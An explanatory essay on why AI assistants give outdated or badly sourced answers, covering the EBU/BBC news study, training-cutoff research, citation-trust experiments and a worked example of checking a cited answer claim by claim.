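RedPajama's effective cutoff for Wikipedia, meaning the date of the version it matched most closely, was about four years earlier than the newest version in its training data. Cheng and colleagues searched the training text of several models and found two causes. New collections of web pages contain much old material, including outdated copies of Wikipedia articles. Developers also try to delete duplicates, but their software misses copies that differ slightly, so several old versions of an article can outnumber the latest one. Making the model larger didn't help, since Pythia models with between 460 million and 12 billion weights had the same effective cutoff.

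For articles from *The New York Times*, the effective cutoff matched the end of the training data in the models Cheng and colleagues tested. Newspapers don't publish a new version of each article every month, so old versions are less likely to outnumber new ones. A model could therefore be fairly current on news but years behind on a reference page that editors keep revising. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for tax advice from a model whose reported cutoff is in 2023 but whose version of the tax code dates from 2022.

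Perplexity measures how well a model predicts wording, which isn't quite the same as knowing facts. A model might predict the 2019 version of an article best and still know who took office in 2022. *LLMLagBench* (2025) tests knowledge of events more directly by asking models questions about different periods. xAI's Grok 4 answered well on events up to late 2024. After that, its performance dropped and it refused to answer far more often. Refusing is the best way for a model to fail, because the user then knows to look elsewhere.

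### The EBU and BBC study

Assistants that can search don't have to depend on old training text, but they still give outdated answers. One of the largest tests of this is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters.

Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The BBC and EBU chose the questions from real audience searches, without regard to difficulty. They included "Who is the Pope?", "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each question began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and broadcasters that normally block AI companies lifted the blocks during the test. Finland's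 Yle asked the questions in both Finnish and Swedish, which made 23 sets of answers. Journalists assessed 2,709 of a possible 2,760 answers.

The 271 journalists rated each answer without knowing which assistant had written it. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialising (adding a point of view that isn't in the source). For accuracy, a "significant" problem was one that could materially mislead a reader. They judged each answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it.

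| Assistant | Any significant problem | Significant sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The journalists found at least a minor problem in 81% of the answers. Significant accuracy problems affected 20% of the answers, ranging from 18% to 22% across the assistants. Missing context affected 14%, and confusion of opinion with fact affected 6%. Of the 1,053 answers with direct quotations, 12% had a significant problem with those quotations.

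Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure, since the other three assistants averaged 18%. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and in 54% it made claims about its sources that were wrong or impossible to verify, such as "according to CBC News" above a list of five links, none of them to CBC. The EBU and BBC think the instruction to use the broadcaster's material may have caused this. If so, ordinary users would see it less often, because they seldom add such an instruction.

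Outdated information was one of the most common factual errors. In late May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the current pope in at least one answer, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. ChatGPT also called Olaf Scholz the German chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg the secretary general of NATO after both had left office. When a Portuguese broadcaster asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 election and ignored the one held the month before.

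Some of these errors came from old sources. Copilot told the BBC that a bird flu vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. The article may well have supported that claim when it was published, but the claim was false in 2025. When an Italian broadcaster asked what NATO does, Copilot relied on a video from 2022 and an article from 2014.

The results by question also suggest that changing facts are harder to get right. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of the answers about deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. However, the highest rate, 48%, was for "Is Trump starting a trade war?", and answering it requires judgement as well as current information.

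An earlier BBC study, from December 2024, found similar mistakes. According to Tech.co's *Study: Half of AI Answers About News Contain 'Significant Issues'*, ChatGPT answered that Rishi Sunak was still prime minister, and Copilot that Nicola Sturgeon was still Scotland's first minister. Between the two rounds, the share of the BBC's answers with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, and the share with a significant accuracy problem from 31% to 25%. The comparison is rough because the first round covered 362 answers and the second 237, and some of the methods changed.

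The broadcasters have a stake in the results, because they were assessing how AI companies treat their own journalism and they use the findings to argue for regulation. But their examples are specific, and errors such as treating Francis as the current pope are clear whatever one thinks of regulation. The study's age is a more important limitation, because the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini it tested ran on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which developers have since replaced with much stronger models.

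The EBU was still citing the 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026). Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports a newer British test, in which researchers put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. They reviewed the answers to 22 questions by hand, on subjects from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the main falsehoods about the sensitive topics. But chatbots sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. They also applied rules from one part of the United Kingdom to all of it, an error that more recent sources alone wouldn't fix.

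### When memory and a page disagree

In two answers in the EBU and BBC study, the model seems to have repeated what it learned in training despite what it had retrieved. Copilot told a Dutch broadcaster that the current pope was Francis and, in the same answer, that he had died on 21 April 2025, citing the Dutch Wikipedia for both. Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility six months after it had happened, although the White House page it cited had the correct information.

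These answers don't prove that memory was the cause, because Copilot may have read a partly updated version of the Wikipedia article that itself contained the contradiction. To find out, researchers would have to give the model pages with different names in them and see whether its answer changed.

It would also be a mistake to have the model always prefer the page. Suppose a model's memory of an office-holder had a 98% chance of being right at its cutoff 15 months ago. With a change every four years on average, the chance that it is still right has fallen to 0.98 × e^(−15/48), or about 72%. Yesterday's newspaper, which is right 95% of the time, names someone else. Assuming that errors in the two are independent:

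- The chance that the newspaper is right and memory is wrong is 0.95 × 0.28, or about 27%.
- The chance that memory is right and the newspaper is wrong is 0.72 × 0.05, or about 4%.

The newspaper is therefore about seven times as likely to be right. But if the disagreement is about Shannon's birthday, the 15 months make no difference. The chance that memory alone is right is 0.98 × 0.05, or 4.9%, and the chance that the newspaper alone is right is 0.02 × 0.95, or 1.9%. Memory is now more likely to be right, although the newspaper and the model are each as reliable as before.

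A good assistant therefore needs to determine whether the fact can change and how old each piece of evidence is, and both are difficult. The study of effective cutoffs showed that a model's information about a subject may be years older than its stated cutoff, so a model that relies on the stated date will treat that information as more current than it is.

### Corrections and retractions

A source can also be discredited after publication. When a journal retracts a paper because of serious errors or misconduct, it tells readers to no longer rely on the findings. The journal usually publishes a notice and marks its own copy, but it can't mark copies on authors' websites and in other archives, or change later papers that cite the findings as established.

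Retracted papers cause problems for a model's memory as well as for retrieval. The model's training text may include the paper, several copies of its abstract and dozens of articles that repeat its conclusion, but only one retraction notice, so the model will tend to learn the conclusion better than the retraction. The risk is greater for an obscure paper, such as one on bridge corrosion, than for a famous one. In 2010, *The Lancet* retracted Andrew Wakefield's 1998 paper linking a vaccine to autism, and so many people have written about the retraction that a model is unlikely to miss it.

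If a search retrieves a copy of a retracted paper that isn't marked as retracted, a model can quote it word for word to support an answer. The same can happen with withdrawn official documents, because withdrawing a document doesn't remove saved copies or articles that quoted it. For example, Techdirt reported in May 2026 that South Africa's government had withdrawn an AI policy that contained fake citations.

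Publishing a correction doesn't ensure that chatbots will use it. Full Fact found that chatbots gave misinformation about AI-generated images, wars and the royal family both before and after it published fact-checks on those subjects.

### Pages that were false from the start

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts within two months: Sarah Chen, Javier Morales, Caitlin Chin, Emma Rodriguez and Mikko Kopponen. In a post that Techdirt republished on 22 June 2026, the EFF's Josh Richman writes that the group tried to contact the site without success. The site then published an article quoting a fictitious EFF executive director, Jared Cohen.

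Richman treats the names as AI hallucinations, though he allows that someone may have made them up without AI. His post doesn't report that any assistant has cited the articles, but an assistant could repeat a quotation from Chin just as it can repeat an invented reference from a real paper. The quotation would be exact, and the page would be real and recent. A reader would probably notice the problem only by looking for Chin on the EFF's own site.

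False pages do more damage when other sites copy them. Suppose three news sites each get 90% of their yes-or-no claims right, and a claim initially seems as likely to be true as false. If one site reports the claim as true, the odds that it is true become 9 to 1. If all three sites investigated independently and agreed, the odds would be 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. But if the other two copied the first, the odds would still be 9 to 1. A reader or model that treats the copies as independent reports will be 99.9% confident when the evidence justifies only 90%.

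Asking several assistants doesn't solve this, because they may all have found the same page. Copied claims can also enter the training text of later models, where repetition makes them easier to learn. This can happen even with claims that were true when they were written. In the training text of the models Cheng and colleagues studied, old copies of Wikipedia articles outnumbered the current versions. Similarly, the many pages that still call Starmer prime minister could outweigh the few that have been updated.

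Some sources are false or misleading on purpose. Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026) reports that Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom organisation, found chatbots passing on material from sanctioned Russian state media. In the EBU and BBC study, ChatGPT and Copilot both cited a Czech site that the army's secret service had identified as spreading Russian disinformation. Other sources mislead only when taken out of context. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented lines from one of the station's comedy programmes as news.

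### Date labels, source ranking and forced searching

Developers can show the date of each source to the model and the reader. The complete input that van Dort and Heuss printed already included the model's training cutoff and the current date. If the input also gave the date of each retrieved page, the model could calculate that its evidence about the prime minister was a year old and write "Keir Starmer, as of September 2025", which would stay true. A reader who saw "2006" beside the Oxford vaccine trial would hardly have believed that it was still under way.

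Date labels can mislead, because a page may show the date of its last edit even if the editor only fixed a spelling mistake in a text from years ago. A label also does not guarantee that the model will draw the right conclusion. Copilot, for example, stated the date of Francis's death and still called him the current pope.

Source ranking determines which pages the model reads. Putting the newest pages first would help with the prime minister example, but it would also favour a site like News-USA Today over an older and better one. Putting official pages first would work well for questions about who holds an office or what a tax rate is. Researchers at the Open Data Institute in London recommend this for questions about British public services. They found that models given example answers to imitate wrote less and became less accurate, because they concentrated on information that the government's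 website didn't support. But official sources have gaps too. When a Belgian broadcaster asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini cited two Kremlin pages and a Russian embassy, and left out the constitutional changes that had allowed him to stay in office.

The choice of sources can greatly affect accuracy. *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, describes research in which models judged claims with and without relevant summaries from PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. The summaries raised accuracy by 233% on average. The best combination had a macro F1 score of 0.90, up from 0.27 without the summaries. (This score combines precision and recall for each possible verdict and averages the results, with 1 as the maximum.) A fact-check normally includes its verdict, so the models mostly had to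 find the answer and accept it. This is easier than checking a new claim, but the result shows that models generally follow good evidence when they get it.

Developers can also force the model to search whenever a question concerns something that might have changed. This prevents it from answering the prime minister question from memory alone, but it doesn't update the index or improve the ranking, and the model may still ignore what it finds. Forced search can even increase errors if a model treats having search results as a reason to answer. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions in August 2024 and none in August 2025, according to figures cited by the EBU and BBC. NewsGuard linked this change to the arrival of web search and saw it as one reason why chatbots repeated more false claims. In the EBU and BBC study, the assistants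 refused only 17 of 3,113 questions.

Forced searching would therefore work better with a rule for when to abstain, which could start from the formula for outdated evidence. To keep the risk below 5% for an office that changes hands every four years, an assistant would have to reject any page more than about two and a half months old. For a death toll that officials revise weekly, the limit would be about nine hours.

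## Why readers trust fluent, cited answers, and how to check one

Assistants seldom decline to answer, so readers have to decide which answers to believe. Most rely on habits that work well with human writers. Someone who writes a clear, detailed paragraph about a bridge's weight limit usually knows something about the bridge, and may lose a reputation or a job if the paragraph is wrong. Someone who adds a footnote has usually opened the work it names. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) argues that readers apply the same habits to generated text and find an author's meaning in it.

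Neither inference is safe, since a model can write fluently about a bridge it has little information about, and can attach a page after writing the answer. A good answer can also cite poor sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026) describes a test of a government-funded service built to answer questions about the EU before a national referendum. Expert reviewers objected to at least one source in over a third of the web-search answers they read, nearly always because they found the source untrustworthy or irrelevant. Some of those answers were fluent and on topic.

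### What citations do to trust

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw either no citations, one or five per answer. The links were relevant for some participants and taken from other participants' questions for the rest. Even the relevant links came from a web search run after ChatGPT had written the answer, so the model hadn't used any of them.

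Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. After adjusting for age, education and other traits, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones only 0.13. According to the abstract, random citations increased trust too, but with about a thousand answers in each group, a difference of 0.13 could easily be chance. Participants saw only a number in brackets unless they moved the mouse over it, which they did for 9.8% of the answers, so it is odd that relevance mattered so much. Differences between the people in the groups may explain part of the gap between relevant and random citations.

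A larger, preregistered experiment gives firmer evidence of a smaller effect. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed answers from Google's AI search on nine topics, such as inflation and vaccines, to 4,927 American adults. Adding reference links raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale. Replacing one of an answer's links with a broken or irrelevant one didn't change trust significantly. This doesn't fully support the paper's summary that references raise trust "even when they are hallucinated", because the other links in those answers still worked.

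People also seem to prefer answers with more irrelevant citations when they compare two answers side by side. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from users who put their own questions to two anonymous search assistants. In a sample of about 800 conversations, a language model judged whether each cited page supported its claim. The association with user preference was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. This is a correlation, so answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in some other way.

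Researchers who judge answers about scientific literature are more selective about citations. *SciArena* (2025) found that they clearly preferred relevant, correctly attributed ones. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of SciArena's comparisons between answers. A typical increase in the variety of sources raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points, while a typical increase in the number of citations lowered it by 3.5. The choice of voters also matters for post-training, because developers who train a model on votes like those in Search Arena may teach it to add citations whether or not they support its claims.

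### How often readers open a source

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American users, and about 95% said they checked chatbot answers some of the time. This is compatible with the 9.8% checking rate in the experiment on citations and trust, since someone who checks one answer in ten does check some of the time. That experiment also counted hovering the mouse over a citation as a check, even if the person never opened the page.

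Participants who checked a citation trusted the answer less, but checking may not have lowered their trust, because doubtful readers are more likely to check. When participants checked a random citation, their average rating was 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citation. Their trust in the chatbot's later answers didn't fall, even though they had just seen a link to something unrelated.

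Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, measured how people used a chatbot's answers as well as how they rated them. They gave 308 participants hard questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Participants saw the chatbot's answer, with or without an explanation and three links, and then submitted their own. The researchers made half of the chatbot's answers wrong, but the linked pages were real and mostly accurate.

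| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| An explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Explanations made people accept more of the chatbot's answers, both right and wrong. Links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one. When the chatbot was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. Those who clicked were still wrong most of the time, although the linked pages mostly contained accurate information.

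People can find contradictions in an answer without opening a source, but they often miss them. The wrong answer about Brazil began with "yes", then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Participants accepted wrong answers that contradicted themselves 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with a consistent explanation.

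### Confident and hedged wording

Warren and colleagues also showed each of 5,151 people a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood pressure drug. Some answers were wrong, including one that gave a starting dose five times too high. Some versions carried a sign of high or low confidence, such as a label, a percentage or a phrase like "Plant experts agree". People rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence ones at 3.62. Correctness made almost exactly the same difference, with right answers rated 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62.

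Warren and colleagues interviewed eight users and found that they disagreed about what a chatbot's confidence means. Some took 85% as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate. Confidence labels are meant to guide readers' checking, but one participant thought a very confident chatbot had already double-checked its answer, "So I wouldn't need to do that".

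Showing readers that an answer is uncertain lowers their trust, but doesn't necessarily make them check it. Li and Aral highlighted passages in orange where Google had found conflicting evidence or none, and sometimes highlighted supported passages in green. Trust fell by 0.16 points, more than references had raised it. Participants also spent about five seconds less on each question, whereas those who saw reference links spent six seconds more. The highlighting seems to have put people off the whole answer instead of directing them to the doubtful parts.

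### Doubting answers that are right

Readers who distrust every answer avoid being misled but also reject answers that are true. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants rejected about a third of the right answers that came with no explanation or links. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so the right answers often looked implausible. People would probably reject fewer right answers to ordinary questions.

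Readers can also think less of a text when they know an AI wrote it. Li and Aral showed some participants the same text as an ordinary search result and told them that no AI had written it. Those participants were more willing to share it, by 0.14 points, and trusted it slightly more, by 0.04 points, though the difference in trust didn't hold up in one of the researchers' statistical checks. In the screenshot experiment, people rated medical answers as less accurate than answers about plants or physics, whether the dose was right or wrong. That caution is sensible, but it doesn't help readers tell a safe dose from a dangerous one.

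Warning signs can make this worse. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which highlighting uncertain text made people accept fewer wrong answers but also reject more right ones. Readers need a better way to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that people's trust in answers based on retrieved documents doesn't always match the quality of those answers.

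### How small error rates add up

Even a very reliable model can make a mistake in most of its long answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that ten claims are all correct is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The table gives the chance that a whole answer is right.

| Chance that each claim is right | 4 claims | 10 claims | 30 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 96% | 90% | 74% |
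| 95% | 81% | 60% | 21% |
| 90% | 66% | 35% | 4% |

These figures matter most when a conclusion depends on every claim, as in a proof or a chain of dates. For someone who needs only one of the ten claims, the chance that it is correct is still 95%.

Errors in real answers are seldom independent. A model that misreads a page may get several claims from it wrong, and once it has written a wrong date, it tends to write later sentences that fit that date. If answers make ten claims each, and each claim has a 95% chance of being right, they average half an error per answer however the errors are distributed. The share of answers with no errors would be 95% if all ten claims were always right or wrong together, but only 50% if no answer had more than one error.

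Dependence between errors also changes what a reader can learn from a spot check. Suppose one answer in ten relies on a bad page and has a 50% error rate, while the others contain no errors. The overall error rate is still 5%, but about 90% of answers are now entirely right. If a reader checks one claim and finds it wrong, each other claim in that answer has a 50% chance of being wrong. If the claim is right, the risk for each other claim falls to about 2.6%. With independent errors, the risk would stay at 5% whatever the reader found.

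### Checking an answer with four claims

Suppose someone asks whether they can cycle to work over a footbridge in Harle, an invented town. An assistant replies:

"Yes. The Harle footbridge, designed by Ilse Brandvoort [1], is open to bicycles from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m. [2]. New decking has ended falls in wet weather [3], and about 1,200 people cross every day [4]."

1. **Split the answer into claims.** It makes four, about the designer, the opening hours, the falls and the number of users. The "Yes" depends only on the opening hours, so a cyclist in a hurry could check that claim and ignore the rest.

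2. **Open the sources.** All four links work. They lead to a magazine profile of Brandvoort, the council's page about the bridge, a council safety report and a council traffic count. Each is on the right subject, and many readers would stop here.

3. **Find the passage.** This can take a while, because, as Schreieder and colleagues found, most citation systems point to a whole document or paragraph and few to a sentence. Searching the profile for "Harle" finds nothing, and its list of Brandvoort's bridges doesn't include this one. The first claim fails. She may still have designed the bridge, but this source gives no reason to think so.

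4. **Compare scope and strength.** The safety report says that falls in wet weather dropped from nine to four in the first winter after the council replaced the decking. "Has ended falls" is too strong, and the report covers only one winter. The third claim fails as written, though the reader can correct it.

5. **Check the date.** The council's page gives exactly the hours in the answer, but the council last updated it in 2024. A notice on the same site, posted last month, bans bicycles until repairs finish in the spring. The second claim is out of date, and the answer to the cyclist's question is now no.

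6. **Look for a second independent source.** The traffic count is recent and gives 1,200 people a day. A local newspaper prints the same number but credits the council, so it adds nothing. A university survey that used its own cameras counted 1,150. The fourth claim passes.

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use the Copilot assistant in Microsoft's web browser. Citations made answers seem more trustworthy to participants, even though they felt no need to check the citations. Those who did check facts often went to the same sources as the assistant.

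### When checking costs more than research

Checking the footbridge answer might take a cyclist 20 minutes, while finding the notice directly on the council's site could take three. When a question has one obvious authority, going to that authority first is usually quicker.

For longer questions, the choice depends on how often the answer will turn out to be unusable. Let n be the number of claims to check, c the time each check takes, R the time it would take to research the question from scratch, and p the chance that the check fails badly enough to make that research necessary anyway. Using the assistant saves time on average if:

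n × c + p × R < R

Suppose a report has 30 claims that take four minutes each to check, and researching the subject from scratch would take three hours. If p, the chance that the report fails and the reader has to start over, is 20%, the reader spends 120 + 0.2 × 180, or 156 minutes on average, which saves 24 minutes. If p is 40%, the average is 192 minutes, 12 more than researching from scratch. The formula slightly understates the report's value, because even a failed report may lead to useful sources.

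Readers can reduce the work by checking only the claims that affect their decision. Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) similarly proposed putting more effort into checking the more important citations in academic papers. However, checking claims one by one doesn't reveal what an answer leaves out. A reader who knows the subject may notice a missing fact, but a beginner who needs a complete picture may have to do the research anyway.

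### What a second model can take over

A second model can do much of the tedious work. It can split an answer into claims, open the links, copy out the relevant passages and flag any claims it finds no passage for. Automatic checkers can also compare claims with passages, though they make mistakes too.

When checking an answer, asking for the source passages is safer than asking for a verdict. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people checking data that an AI had extracted from documents: the full source text, retrieved passages and a language model's explanation. With the explanations, people judged answers quickly, but they trusted the AI too much and were less likely to notice errors. Müller and colleagues cite an earlier study with a similar result, in which help from a language model improved people's judgement of claims but worsened it when the model was convincingly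 wrong.

A second model's verdict is even less reliable if that model hasn't opened the sources. Hou and colleagues had four open models choose between cited answers without access to the cited works, so the models could respond only to how the citations looked in the text. All four favoured answers with more varied citations more strongly than the human researchers did. One, Skywork-Critic-70B, also strongly preferred fewer citations.

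A second model is not an independent source either, since its training text and search results may overlap with the first model's. If it reads the council's page from 2024, it will correctly report that the page supports the opening hours, but unless someone looks for a newer notice, the cyclist will still arrive to find the bridge closed to bicycles.
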